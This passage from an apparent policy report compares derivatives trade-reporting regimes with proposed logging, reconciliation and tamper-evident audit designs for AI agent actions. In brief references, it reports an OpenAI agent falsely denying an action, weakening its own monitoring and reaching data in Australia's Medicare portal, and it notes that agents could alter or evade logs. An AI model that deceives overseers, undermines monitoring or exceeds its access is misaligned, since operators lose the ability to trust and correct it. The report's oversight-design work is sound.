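| 2 | The purchasing agent hands over the task | P, for A | P |
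| 3 | The sub-agent orders 10,000 parts | P, for A | P and B |
| 4 | The sub-agent pays | P, for A | P and C |
| 5 | B announces the delivery | B | B and A |

M is missing from the table because the action code does not exist yet when M's model writes the order, before P turns the text into a request. P can send M the purchase reference with each piece of text for the model. It should also store M's number for the response that led to the order, so that an investigator could ask M for the reasoning trace for that response.

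Rule 6 prevents a practical problem as well as a statistical one. If B's reply gets lost and the sub-agent sends the order again, the code shows B that it is the same order, so B can ship the parts only once. If the repeat order had a new code, B might ship the order twice, for a total of 20,000 parts. If the sub-agent notices its mistake and lowers the quantity to 1,000, the new order carries the old code, so B knows which order it replaces.

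The time limit for issuing the code has to be much tighter than for swaps. A bank can wait until the next morning for a UTI because it has already agreed the trade, but an agent may place an order, pay for it and shut down within a minute, so the request has to include the code.

### Codes that already exist

The LEI can identify organisations in agent records without any change. It has global rules, free public data and a price most companies would barely notice. The main problem is coverage, since most companies that buy machine parts have never needed an LEI. Until they get one, they could use their national business registration number, prefixed with the country.

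The purchase reference could use the trace ID format from *Trace Context*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. These IDs are 32 characters long, exactly the space a UTI leaves after the LEI, so software that already produces them could add the LEI of the organisation that runs it. However, the standard lets a recipient start a new trace with a new ID, so a further rule would have to require B to keep the ID it received.

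The trace standard's code for a single step is 16 characters long. A platform that created ten billion of these codes at random could expect about three accidental repeats, so the action code needs to be longer.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 IETF standard, can carry the delegation chain. When an agent asks another service to do something, it presents a token, a kind of digital pass. The token can name the user, the agent now acting and the agents that acted before it. Under the standard, a service may not use the earlier agents' names to decide whether to allow a request. The chain would still help an investigator, but it needs an extra field for the limits each party set.

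Products often have codes too. The numbers under the bar codes on packaged goods distinguish a single item from a pack of ten. If A's instruction had contained the number for one part and the sub-agent's order had contained the number for a pack, software could have detected the difference before B shipped anything. Many specialised machine parts have no such number, but B's LEI followed by B's catalogue number would be enough to identify them.

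Companies will still need a reason to use all these codes, and "no LEI, no trade" suggests that payment services could give them one. Services such as C handle purchases for many buyers and sellers, and financial authorities already supervise them. A rule could forbid them to pay on an agent's instruction unless the request included an operator's LEI and an action code. The rule might start with business purchases above, say, €10,000, so that a small workshop would not need an LEI for its agent to buy screws.

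## Whether both sides of an interaction should report it

A shared action code lets an investigator compare P's record of an order with B's, but only if both companies recorded the order. For derivatives, the EU's dual-sided rule generally requires each party to report the contract, while the US single-sided rule requires only one report, from the clearing house if there is one and otherwise usually from the swap dealer.

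The single-sided rule is cheaper, and it gives the authority one record of each swap to add up. But the authority has no second record to check the amount against, and if the dealer forgets to report a swap, the authority may never learn that it exists.

### Comparing two reports of one swap

Suppose banks X and Y agree an interest rate swap for €50 million, and each reports it to a different repository. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1858 of 10 June 2022* (2022) makes the repositories responsible for reconciling the two reports. In outline, it works like this:

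1. To pair the reports, X's repository looks for a second report with the same UTI and the same two LEIs. If it has none, it asks the other repositories.
2. To match them, the repositories compare the two banks' entries field by field. Some fields must agree exactly. Others have a tolerance, a small difference that still counts as a match.
3. To resolve the differences, the repositories tell both banks which fields disagree. The banks check the contract, and the one that made the mistake sends a correction, which goes through the same comparison.

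With some invented tolerances, the second step might produce this result:

| Field | X's report | Y's report | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notional amount | €50,000,000 | €5,000,000 | None | Mismatch |
| Fixed rate | 3% | 3% | None | Match |
| Time of the agreement | 09:14 | 09:31 | One hour | Match |
| Size of the swap's current value | €412,000 | €409,000 | 5% | Match |

If X and Y had used different UTIs, as many firms did in 2014, the process would have stopped at the first step and left two unpaired reports.

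*Reconciliation of data by trade repositories*, the parallel rule for securities financing (in which firms lend securities or borrow cash against them), limits reconciliation to trades that both parties must report and excludes reports that a later message has marked as errors. The repository uses the latest value for each field, so a mistake that a firm has already corrected does not trigger a false alarm.

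The number of fields compared strongly affects how many reports match. The trade association ISDA opposes the dual-sided rule. According to its April 2026 paper, *Why streamlining of transaction reporting by adoption of Single Sided Reporting*, the rewritten EU rules nearly tripled the number of fields that repositories compare, to more than 90, and added another 61 two years later. If two parties agree on any given field 99.9% of the time, and errors in different fields are unrelated, about 99% of paired reports would match completely with ten fields, but only 86% would with 150.

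A leading repository pairs 92.3% of reports but matches only 81.2%, according to figures ISDA obtained from it. A mismatch in one minor field may be enough to count as a failure, so the 81.2% figure does not mean that nearly a fifth of the amounts are wrong.

It also matters how closely the two reports must match. In securities financing, repositories compare up to 96 fields, and 83 of them must agree exactly, according to ICMA, a trade association for the capital markets. ICMA blames many mismatches on timing, differences in how firms book a trade, and optional fields that only one party fills in. An authority would want to know about some of these mismatches, but probably not most.

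### The improvement since 2024

ESMA tracks how often the two sides disagree. One indicator compares the number of open trades each party reports with the other. If X reports 100 trades with Y, and Y reports only 80 with X, some reports are missing or duplicated. Another indicator makes the same comparison for positions, each of which combines several trades, and a third counts unpaired reports.

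In mid-2024, mismatched trade counts and unpaired reports each affected about 30% of records, and mismatched position counts affected 55%. ESMA reported that all three had fallen to roughly 10–12% by the end of 2025. Part of the fall probably came from firms getting used to the new reporting format. The position figure had already dropped to 22% by December 2024.

The authorities also used the indicators to decide which firms to contact. In late 2024 ESMA asked 18 national authorities to approach 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of the 228 cases. ESMA attributes this largely to the follow-up. Some of those cases would have improved anyway, because ESMA had picked firms with serious problems at a time when data were improving everywhere.

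When the two counts differ, ESMA cannot tell which party made the mistake. Someone has to approach both, and if they are in different countries, two national authorities may get involved. This is slow, but under a single-sided rule the authorities would not have known about these disagreements. In an earlier round of the same dispute, a commentator in Markets Media's *ESMA holds firm on double sided reporting* said that the "acid test" for single-sided reporting would come when authorities had to check the data's accuracy. The EU's low matching rates are poor evidence that its data are worse than American data, because a country that collects one report per swap has no matching rate to publish.

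High matching rates would not prove that the data are right either. If X and Y both enter an index's roll date as the effective date, their reports match but are both wrong. Firms also have a reason to make their reports agree whether or not the result is correct. ESMA's *Interim Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026) notes that some firms said parties settle on a value only after they find a mismatch, and that the correction "does not necessarily reflect the economic reality".

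### The dispute over dropping the second report

In 2026, ESMA identified dual-sided reporting as one of the three main causes of reporting costs. Besides sending the report, firms have to exchange UTIs, investigate mismatches and send corrections, and the burden is heaviest for smaller firms. EFAMA, which represents European fund managers, wants to abolish dual-sided reporting and calls it the most resource-intensive and least efficient feature of the EU regime.

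Former CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia, who later became ISDA's chief executive, does too. In The Full FX's *ISDA Urges EU to “Seize the Moment” on Reporting*, he argues that the change would reduce the number of reports, avoid mismatches and bring the EU into line with other jurisdictions. It would avoid mismatches because there would be no second report to compare, but the errors behind them could remain.

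ISDA argues more convincingly that the parties to a swap already check its terms for their own reasons. They have to confirm the contract promptly and compare their portfolios under a separate part of EMIR. If one thinks the swap is for €50 million and the other thinks €5 million, they will soon disagree about how much collateral to post or how much interest to pay. ISDA points out that payments and deliveries fail much less often than reports fail to match. It wants clearing houses to report the trades that go through them, because they already hold data that both sides have checked.

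These checks are good evidence that the two banks' books agree, but a bank can still make a mistake when it turns its books into the report it sends the authority. X might record €50 million correctly, confirm it with Y and pay the right interest, while its reporting software drops a zero. Nobody would lose money, so neither bank would have a commercial reason to notice. ISDA's comparison found that the books agree more often than the reports do, which suggests that many errors arise at this stage and that the reports most need checking.

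Authorities strongly opposed removing the second report. They warned that removal could weaken data quality, blur responsibility and lead to more missing or incorrect reports, according to ESMA's slides for a hearing in May, *Call for Evidence on Comprehensive approach for the simplification* (2026). Authorities don't bear most of the cost of reconciliation, and the firms that want to end it don't have to supervise the market with the remaining data. But two reporting infrastructures and a regional banking association also considered the second report essential, so opinion did not divide simply between those who pay and those who use the data.

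In July, ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026) accepted that reconciliation was the main cost of dual-sided reporting, but rejected a full move to single-sided reporting because authorities would lose the independent data they use to check whether reports are consistent and complete. It recommended wider use of delegated reporting instead. Whenever a financial firm trades with a non-financial one, the financial firm would generally report for both and be legally liable for the reports. Today this is compulsory only if the non-financial firm is below a size threshold.

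Non-financial firms make up about 55% of those required to report but account for less than 10% of reported trades, so this would help many companies while affecting little of the data. ESMA left the rules for other trades until later. In principle, the "most sophisticated" party would report for both, although two financial firms might each continue to report some or all of the data. Where one party reports for both, ESMA would also end the repositories' reconciliation of the two reports, but the parties would still have to compare their portfolios with each other.

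The proposal needs new legislation, but it has some support in the European Parliament. ISDA (2026) noted in July that Markus Ferber, who leads the Parliament's work on the file, favours compulsory delegation over true single-sided reporting.

### What delegation does to the check

Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example has grown above the size threshold, and its bank now reports the €50 million swap for both. If the bank's software drops a zero, both reports will give the notional amount as €5 million, and they will match despite the error. ISDA makes the same objection to delegation, arguing that the reports will always match if one party supplies the economic terms for both.

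Delegation therefore keeps two reports but mostly loses the independence that ESMA gave as its reason for rejecting the single-sided rule. The manufacturer must still supply details that the bank could not reasonably know, and remains responsible for them. The authority also still gets a complete entry for each party, which helps it trace who has taken on a risk and who has passed it on. But the authority no longer has a second, independent account of the amount, the rate or the dates, or of whether the swap exists.

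The loss is modest if delegation applies only to trades with non-financial firms. If it spread to most trades between financial firms, the EU would have something very close to single-sided reporting, but with twice as many reports. ISDA adds that a party that delegates its reporting needs agreements and data connections with each bank it trades with, where it might now need only one connection to a repository, and that it still has to check what the banks report about it.

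A smaller second report might be a better compromise. The bank would send the full report, and the manufacturer would send only the UTI, the bank's LEI, the notional amount and the start and end dates. Comparing the two would reveal a missing swap or a dropped zero without disputes over optional fields. Some respondents similarly suggested that ESMA limit reconciliation to key fields. ESMA has gone only a little way in this direction. It plans to be more lenient about the name of the underlying index, a free-text field where two firms can easily write the same name differently.

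### An operator's log and a service's log

For AI agents, the two sides of an interaction are usually the operator whose agent sends a request and the organisation whose service receives it. In A's purchase, P keeps a record of the order on A's behalf, and B keeps its own. A program could match the two records by the action code and the LEIs of A and B, then compare the item, quantity and price.

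If the sub-agent had confused packs with single parts, comparing the two records the same day could reveal the misunderstanding before B shipped anything. But if it had ordered the wrong number, both records would show 10,000, so B's record wouldn't help detect the error.

A record that exists on only one side can be more revealing than a mismatch.

| Where the record is | Innocent explanation | More serious explanation |
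|---|---|---|
| Only in the operator's log | The request got lost on the way | The agent logged an action it never took, or the service is hiding one |
| Only in the service's log | The operator's logging software failed | The agent avoided the log, someone deleted the entry, or an impostor used the operator's identity |

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done, so an agent's own account is not enough. An agent might also be able to change its operator's log, but it is much less likely to be able to change a supplier's or bank's records.

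### Estimating what neither side recorded

Comparing two logs can also show roughly how many actions are missing from both. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month, and the operators' logs and the services' logs each miss a random 5% of them, for unrelated reasons.

Each side then records 950,000 actions. The two sides have 902,500 of these in common, which is 95% of 95% of the total. Only one side records another 95,000, and neither records the remaining 2,500.

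An investigator would not know the true total, but could work it out. Of the 950,000 actions in the services' logs, 902,500 are also in the operators' logs, which is 95%. If the operators' logs catch 95% of the actions that the services recorded, they probably catch 95% of all actions. So their 950,000 records must be 95% of the total:

950,000 × 950,000 ÷ 902,500 = 1,000,000

Biologists count animals in the same way. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch have a mark.

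The calculation depends heavily on the shared action code. Suppose the code fails in 10% of the cases that both sides recorded, perhaps because some services replace it with their own order number. Only 812,250 actions can now be paired by their codes. The other 90,250 look like two separate actions each, so the number of one-sided records jumps from 95,000 to 275,500. The estimate becomes:

950,000 × 950,000 ÷ 812,250 ≈ 1,111,000

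The investigator would overcount the agents' actions by 111,000. Someone might then waste weeks looking for unrecorded activity when the fault was in the codes.

The investigator could find the problem by taking 1,000 one-sided records at random and looking for partners by time, amount and company. About 655 would have a partner. Applying that share to all 275,500 one-sided records recovers roughly the 90,250 missing pairs and corrects the estimate. Sampling also shows how well the action code works more accurately than asking companies whether they use it.

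### When two logs have the same gaps

The estimate also fails if the two sides tend to miss the same actions. Suppose A and B both use platform P, and P's software writes both logs. If the software stops working for a while and misses 5% of the actions, those actions will be missing from both logs.

| Situation | Recorded by both | Apparently one side only | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
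| Unrelated gaps, working codes | 902,500 | 95,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unrelated gaps, codes fail in 10% of pairs | 812,250 | 275,500 | About 1,111,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One platform writes both logs | 950,000 | 0 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last case has the worst gap. Every record has a partner and every field matches, but 50,000 actions are missing and the logs contain no sign of them. Delegated trade reports have the same weakness, since one bank's software produces both sides' reports.

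Two logs can have the same gaps even when different companies write them. Both companies may use the same faulty logging product. A request that times out may look like a failure to both sides, so neither records it even though the payment went through. A service may also build its record from the agent's description of the request instead of from what it received, so its log only repeats the agent's.

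Planted test actions would show how independent the logs are. An auditor could send 10,000 small, harmless orders through the system over several weeks and search both logs for them. If each side misses 5% for unrelated reasons, about 25 should be missing from both logs. If 500 are missing from both, the logs have the same gaps, and the estimate is worthless. Neither the operators nor the agents should know which orders are tests, or they might take extra care with them.

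Each record should also state who wrote it, just as EU derivatives reports name the party responsible for reporting. An analyst could then exclude pairs of records written by the same party when calculating how often the two sides' records match. Otherwise the matching rate would rise whenever an organisation delegated its logging to the company on the other side.

### Which actions are worth recording twice

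A second record takes less extra work for agent actions than for derivatives, because the receiving organisation usually makes one anyway. B needs to know what to ship, and C needs to know whom to pay. They would only have to add the action code and keep a few fields in the common format. Investigating mismatches would take more work. If each field agrees 99.9% of the time, a million actions would produce about 10,000 mismatched pairs of records with ten fields per record, and about 139,000 with 150 fields.

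The comparison should therefore cover few fields and concentrate on actions that are hard to undo or that harm someone outside the operator.

| Type of action | Records to keep | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large payments and binding orders | Operator and service | Every action, ideally before money or goods move |
| Deleting or changing another organisation's data | Operator and service | Every action |
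| Gaining access to confidential data, or granting it to others | Operator and service | Every change of access, and a sample of the reading |
| Small, frequent purchases | Operator and service | Daily totals, with a sample of individual orders |
| Reading public web pages, drafting text, planning | Operator only | None |

Comparing daily totals takes less work than matching every record, and is much like ESMA's comparison of trade counts. If A's agents placed 412 small orders with B and B received 415, the two companies know to look for the three extra orders. The counts would still match if an order for 10,000 parts replaced one for 1,000, so the companies should also compare the total value of the orders.

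Even a simple lookup needs care, because an agent may reach data that its operator never meant it to see, as the OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal shows. The service's record may then be the only one anybody thinks to examine. Having both sides record every page an agent opens would be excessive, but the service should always record which operator's agent gained access and what it was allowed to read.

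Some organisations that agents deal with will be too small to run compatible software. A workshop that receives three orders a week could let the buyer's platform write the record for both sides, as a manufacturer lets its bank report a swap. That would spare the workshop the expense but leave the authority with only one account of the order. For larger orders, the platform could email the workshop a one-line summary of the item, quantity and price, and ask it to confirm them against its order book before payment goes through.

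## What automatic checks catch and who answers for errors

Many of an agent's actions will have only one record, so there will be nothing to compare it with. Before any comparison, trade repositories run simpler automatic checks on derivatives reports. Repositories checked very little when EU reporting began, and ESMA introduced compulsory checks during 2014 and 2015. By early 2025, repositories were rejecting only one or two reports in a hundred. Yet a few months later, more than a quarter of the open derivatives that ESMA examined had no valuation.

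### Four kinds of check

The bank's report of the manufacturer's €50 million swap could go wrong in several ways, and no single check would catch them all.

| Check | What it tests | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether every required field has a permitted kind of value | The notional amount contains letters | The amount is €5 million |
| Consistency | Whether fields, or successive reports, fit together | The swap ends before it starts | Both dates are a year late |
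| Plausibility | Whether a value is believable, given similar trades | The amount is €50 billion | The amount is €55 million |
| Completeness | Whether every swap and every required update has arrived | The bank never reported the swap | The bank reported every swap, but with wrong amounts |

Format and consistency checks need only the reports, so a repository can run them immediately and send a faulty report back. Plausibility checks take more judgement. *A small step for EMIR, a giant leap for transparency*, by Agostoni, Calabrese and colleagues, describes how staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board carry them out. Software looks for unusual values every day, and an expert then decides whether each one is an error.

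When a value fails a plausibility check, the repository should ask the firm about it rather than reject it automatically, because some unusual values are real. The London Whale's position was unusually large, and a rule against such positions would have removed it from the data that should have revealed it.

Some errors show up only when someone compares both parties' reports. If the swap is currently worth €400,000 to the bank, the bank should report plus €400,000 and the manufacturer minus €400,000. Agostoni and colleagues found many trades in which both sides reported the same sign, often because the less experienced party had copied the other's figure without reversing it. If both values are positive, the reports imply that both parties are gaining from the same swap.

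Completeness is the hardest property to check from inside the repository. If neither party reports a swap, nothing in the repository shows that it exists. Someone has to start from another list, such as the bank's own books, and look for each swap in the repository.

### The EMIR REFIT launch

The rewritten EU rules of April 2024 were a large test of format checks. Firms had 18 months to prepare, and ESMA published the schema, validation rules and detailed guidance in advance. Repositories still rejected about 20% of records at launch, according to ESMA. *Regis-TR and the Emir Refit blame game*, an article on Risk.net, put the figure at nearly 25%.

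At the launch, repositories could read almost all the files and rejected only 0.23% of them. Most of the problems were therefore in individual records, for example where a firm had left a mandatory field empty. By February 2025 the rejection rate for records had fallen to between 1% and 2.5%. The average before the new rules was 1.4%, and ESMA expects a rate close to zero.

Some repositories were also at fault. ESMA found that some delivered important functions only after the launch, and one had repeated problems after upgrading its systems. The Risk.net article also reported that some records went missing, which is worse than a rejection because the sender may not know anything is wrong. It described calls to stagger future launches so that not everyone switches on the same day.

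### Errors in accepted reports

The rejection rate mainly shows how well firms have learned the format. It had already stabilized when the reporting of valuations, one of the most important fields, was getting worse. A valuation is the current worth of a contract, and authorities need it to see who would lose money if a bank failed. According to ESMA's indicators, valuations were missing for about 13% of open derivatives in December 2024 and more than 25% in the second quarter of 2025. The share fell to around 10% only late that year.

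Format checks could not have prevented this, because a firm can report a new swap and send its valuations later in separate messages. If the bank never sends a valuation, there is no message to reject. To find the gap, someone has to go through all open swaps and list those without a valuation.

The share of outdated valuations fell more steadily, from 25% in mid-2024 to below 5% by late 2025. ESMA links this decline to firmer reminders from supervisors and to automated controls at the repositories. Over the same period, the share of derivatives with a blank end date, or one more than 51 years away, fell from about 11% to 2%. A blank end date can leave an expired swap counted in an authority's totals.

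These problems are old. *Central banks and trade repositories derivatives data* (Serena Garralda and Tissot, 2018), a Bank for International Settlements report, presents a survey of 50 central banks and describes how the ECB cleaned its EMIR data. The ECB found "systematic misreporting", including missing reports, wrong LEIs and contracts that firms had failed to close. It dropped about 20% of trades before using the data.

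Trades were most often dropped because the two sides reported different values, and both values could be legitimate if the firms used different models or valued the trade at different times. That 20% is therefore not an error rate. The number of dropped trades had also been falling.

*Two is company, three's a crowd*, a study by two ECB statisticians (Skrzypczynski and Pérez-Duarte, 2018), helps separate errors from innocent differences. According to a summary by Agostoni and colleagues, it found that up to 55% of trades had a report from only one side. Slightly more than half of these had a good explanation, usually that the other party was outside the EU or was a private individual. The rest, about a quarter of all trades, looked like misreporting.

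Poor data also led institutions to repeat each other's work. More than 80% of the central banks in the survey ran their own quality checks, so dozens of institutions were separately looking for duplicates and outliers that the reporting firms could have corrected once.

### How ESMA follows up errors

National authorities, not ESMA, supervise most of the firms that report, so the two levels have agreed a routine for dealing with errors:

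1. Every month, ESMA calculates what share of records fails each of its indicators, such as missing valuations.
2. If an indicator is too high, usually above 5%, ESMA sends the national authorities the names of the firms that contribute most and details of the errors.
3. The authorities contact the firms, then tell ESMA what they learned and which cases were false alarms.
4. ESMA measures the same firms again later.

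The round that began in late 2024 used 17 indicators, up from 11 a year earlier. A year later, 149 of the 228 problems had shrunk by at least half, which is a good result for what was mostly a series of enquiries. The other 79 had not improved that much.

Errors are concentrated in a few firms, so contacting those firms can have a large effect. Agostoni and colleagues compared clearing houses' reports of trades with their members in early 2024 to the members' own reports of those trades. The members' total was about a third higher. By the end of April the gap had fallen to about 5% because two firms had improved their reports.

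The authority also has to know which company to contact about errors, because the company that sends a report is not always the one legally responsible for it. The 2024 rules added a field for the entity responsible for reporting. The share of records with a wrong entry in this field fell from 1.6% to 0.6%. ESMA had included the field in its follow-up even though the error rate was well below 5%, because a wrong entry could lead an authority to contact the wrong firm about all the other errors in a report.

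### What fines have achieved

EU authorities rarely punish reporting errors. In 2024 they imposed two measures for breaches of the EMIR reporting duty, one in Finland and one in Germany, with fines totalling €90,000. In 2023 they imposed seven, with fines of €342,705. According to ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025), 11 national authorities took 158 enforcement actions over data quality between 2020 and 2023, but 144 of those actions concerned MiFIR.

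ESMA's own fines on repositories have also been small. It fined DTCC €64,000 in 2016 and Regis-TR €56,000 in 2019 for failing to give regulators direct and immediate access to data, according to A-Team Insight's *EMIR and MiFID Transaction Reporting Challenges Continue to Trouble Firms and Regulators*.

British and American penalties have been far larger. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its case against Merrill Lynch International in its *Final Notice* (2017). A-Team Insight describes two later FCA fines for errors in securities reports under MiFID. The CFTC (2023) announced penalties against three banking groups on one day.

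| Authority and year | Firm | Penalty | Reporting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, 2017 | Merrill Lynch International | £34.5 million | 68.5 million derivatives reports never sent |
| FCA, 2019 | Goldman Sachs | Over £34 million | More than 220 million errors in nine and a half years |
| FCA, 2019 | UBS | Over £27 million | More than 135 million errors in the same period |
| CFTC, 2023 | Goldman Sachs | $30 million, partly for other failures | More than 20 million swaps, probably an underestimate |
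| CFTC, 2023 | JPMorgan | $15 million | More than 40 million swaps missing or wrong |
| CFTC, 2023 | Bank of America and Merrill Lynch International | $8 million | Nearly 4 million swaps missing or wrong |

Even these penalties are modest per report. Merrill Lynch International paid about 50 pence for each missing report, and JPMorgan paid about 38 cents for each swap.

A reporting error at Merrill Lynch lasted two years. When the bank traded on an exchange for a customer, it had to report one trade with the customer and another with the exchange. Its trading system did not store the exchange side as a separate trade, so the reporting software had to create it. Because one data table was wrong, the software never created the second report for trades through some brokers outside the EU. Repositories could not catch the error by rejecting reports, since the missing reports were never submitted.

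The bank's own internal review, opened in February 2014, the month reporting began, noted that the division responsible had no oversight to establish whether its reports were complete and accurate. Staff counted trades daily, but this did not reveal the gap. In May 2015 they tested only nine trades and found nothing wrong. Even if they had picked the nine at random from a full list, they would have had a 39% chance of picking no missing trades if one trade in ten had been missing.

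In November 2015, the FCA asked the bank a question about its reports. This led the bank to test particular categories of trade, and by January it had found the fault, which its internal monitoring had missed for almost two years.

An earlier FCA fine of £13.2 million, for errors in the bank's reports of securities trades, may even have delayed the discovery. Because of its enforcement history, the bank automated the tests of those reports first and left derivatives until later. The fine changed the bank's behaviour mainly for the type of report it concerned. The same company appeared in the CFTC's 2023 case, for swap reporting failures that went back to about 2015.

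US penalties for reporting failures have grown, but the failures have continued. In September 2019 the CFTC fined six institutions a combined $6 million for failures in swap reporting and risk management (Spafford, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Reporting for Duty*). Four years later, three banking groups paid $53 million.

Nobody has compared follow-up and fines under controlled conditions. The closest thing to a test is EU reporting of securities financing, which shows that data can improve a good deal without fines. Authorities imposed no sanctions for this reporting from 2020 to 2024, and the share of securities lending records missing a market value still fell from 26% in March 2023 to 8.5% at the end of 2024, largely because a few big firms improved. But the two sides' counts of open trades continued to differ for about 35% of records.

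On this evidence, following up with firms corrects errors better than fining them does. Follow-up reaches firms within months, whereas fines often arrive years later, after the people who needed the data have had to work without it. The possibility of a fine probably makes firms take an enquiry more seriously, so authorities need both. They should save fines for firms that know they have no adequate test and fail to build one, because penalizing every error a firm finds would discourage it from looking. A useful intermediate step is the CFTC's order against Goldman Sachs, which requires the bank to write a plan to fix its reporting and pay an outside consultant to assess it.

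### Tests for agent logs

When an agent's records are missing or wrong, an authority must first decide whom to contact. Platform P writes the records of A's purchases and may do the same for thousands of other companies. A should answer for whether its purchases are recorded at all, because it chose the platform. P should answer for faults in the logging software, because only P can fix them and one fix would help all its customers.

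P should have to pass a conformance test before its records count. A standards body could publish a few hundred sample actions with the correct record of each, and P's software would have to produce the same records. The most important samples are the awkward cases, such as an order in packs of ten, a cancelled order, a request the agent resends after a delay, or a sub-agent that shuts down immediately after paying.

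The test must start from the actions rather than the records. Merrill Lynch tested samples of its data for accuracy before the launch but did not check that every trade produced a report. P should repeat the test whenever it changes its software. New rules could also apply to a small group of platforms first. If a fifth of that group's records failed, the other platforms would have time to avoid the same mistakes.

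Some faults will appear only in real use. Test events planted there can reveal gaps in a single log as well as in a pair. If P's software loses 1% of actions at random, 300 test events have about a 95% chance of revealing the loss. But losses are not always random. Merrill Lynch's missing reports all came from particular kinds of trade. Similarly, 300 orders through P's usual ordering tool would not reveal faults in a payment tool P added last week, so each tool and each route to an outside service needs its own test events.

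A third test compares the log with bills, which companies already have. If payment service C's monthly statement lists 1,040 payments by A's agents and P's log contains 1,000, P has to explain the difference. The count has to come from a system that does not depend on the logging software. Merrill Lynch's daily count probably failed because the trading system had no separate entries for the missing trades.

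M's bill to P is a rougher guide, because it depends on how much text the model processed, and one response may contain several tool calls or none. Still, if M's bill for a day is normal but P's log is half its usual length, someone should find out why.

Operators could also help if they could easily see what the log records about them. Agostoni and colleagues propose that repositories send each firm a short table of totals, because a firm may ignore thousands of detailed warnings but notice at a glance that its total is absurd. P could send A a weekly summary of the number of orders, the quantity of each part and the amount spent with each supplier, and the manager who knows what A needs might immediately spot the 10,000 parts.

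### What a hash-chained log can prove

All these tests assume that nobody changes the log afterwards. A hash chain makes changes visible by including in each record the hash of the one before it. P's log of the purchase might look like this, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee asks for 1,000 parts | None | 4f2a |
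| 2 | Purchasing agent hands over the task | 4f2a | 91c0 |
| 3 | Sub-agent orders 10,000 parts | 91c0 | d7e3 |
| 4 | Sub-agent pays | d7e3 | 08b5 |

If someone at P later changes 10,000 to 1,000, record 3 gets a different hash, perhaps 6b19. Record 4 still contains the old hash, d7e3, so the two no longer match. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate record 4 and every later record. Anyone who controls the whole log can do that, so an outsider also needs to hold a hash.

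The Agent Flight Recorder, built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, does this in batches. It combines the hashes of 100 records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. It publishes that hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. To prove later that record 3 was in the batch, P needs to show only that record and about seven hashes, so the other 99 records can stay private.

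Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with artificial logs of 10,000 records at ten different places and measured how often each version of the system noticed.

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
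| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last record, since no later record contained its hash. Two versions of a log can each be consistent, so only a hash published outside P reveals which one came first. There were no false alarms. These results mostly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts. They are less informative about attackers who try other methods, such as stealing keys.

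The overhead is low. A typical record took 48 millionths of a second to write, compared with 20 for a plain log, and needed 512 bytes instead of 272. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 records cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network, at assumed fees, but $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. For an agent that writes 10,000 records a day, publishing on the cheaper network would cost about 23 cents a day. That agent would take about 14 minutes to fill a batch, and an intruder could still rewrite the records in it until P published their hash.

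A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone to hold the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an independent timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have agreed on an auditor. Since A, P, B and C must agree on a record format anyway, they could choose such a service at the same time.

The records can still be false. If P's software writes 1,000 when the sub-agent orders 10,000, the chain preserves the wrong number. It also preserves anything an intruder writes after taking over P's computer. The recorder also leaves out the model's reasoning, so the records would not explain the order even if every number were right.

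An unbroken chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say completeness is not one of their goals. If the sub-agent pays through a tool that the recorder does not monitor, the log omits the payment and the next recorded action becomes the next link. If Merrill Lynch had put every report it sent into a hash chain, the chain would have been intact with 68.5 million reports missing. An agent that weakens its own monitoring, as OpenAI's did, could also leave an intact chain with actions missing.

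Special hardware could reduce this risk by proving to outsiders that P runs an approved version of the recording software and sends every tool call through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work. Until that work is done, planted events and C's payment statements are better evidence than any hash that the log is complete.

### The four checks and the order for 10,000 units

Suppose P's log contains the eleven core fields and the purchase extension, and P runs all four checks before the sub-agent's order leaves.

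| Check | What P's software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The quantity with the rule that it must be a whole number above zero | Passes |
| Consistency within the order | The total price with the quantity multiplied by the price per part | Passes |
| Consistency across the purchase | The quantity in the order with the employee's instruction | Flags 10,000 against 1,000 |
| Plausibility | The quantity with A's earlier orders for this part | Flags it if A usually buys about 1,000 |
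| Completeness | The records with the steps of the purchase so far | Passes |

The comparison across the purchase is the most useful because it works even if A has never bought the part before. It needs the shared reference, 7731, to find the instruction, and a quantity field that counts single parts in both records. It would not matter whether the purchasing agent or the sub-agent made the mistake.

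The comparison fails if the employee never gave a number. People may well tell an agent to "order enough for the spring", and then P can only ask whether 10,000 is plausible. It also fails if the sub-agent confuses packs with parts and P's software records 1,000, unless B sends back its own record of the quantity before shipping.

P should hold a flagged order and show the employee both numbers rather than reject it, because A may have a good reason for the order, such as a supplier's minimum quantity. If A places 1,000 orders a day and P holds 2% of them, someone has to review 20 a day, which is manageable. At 20% it would be 200, and people would probably start approving them without reading. P could hold only orders that exceed the instruction by, say, more than 10% and €500.

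P's log should also record whether the check ran, what it found and who approved the order. If the employee saw both numbers and approved 10,000, A is responsible for the order. If P never ran the check, P needs to fix that fault for every company that uses its platform.

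## Who could see the data, what regulators did with it and what it cost

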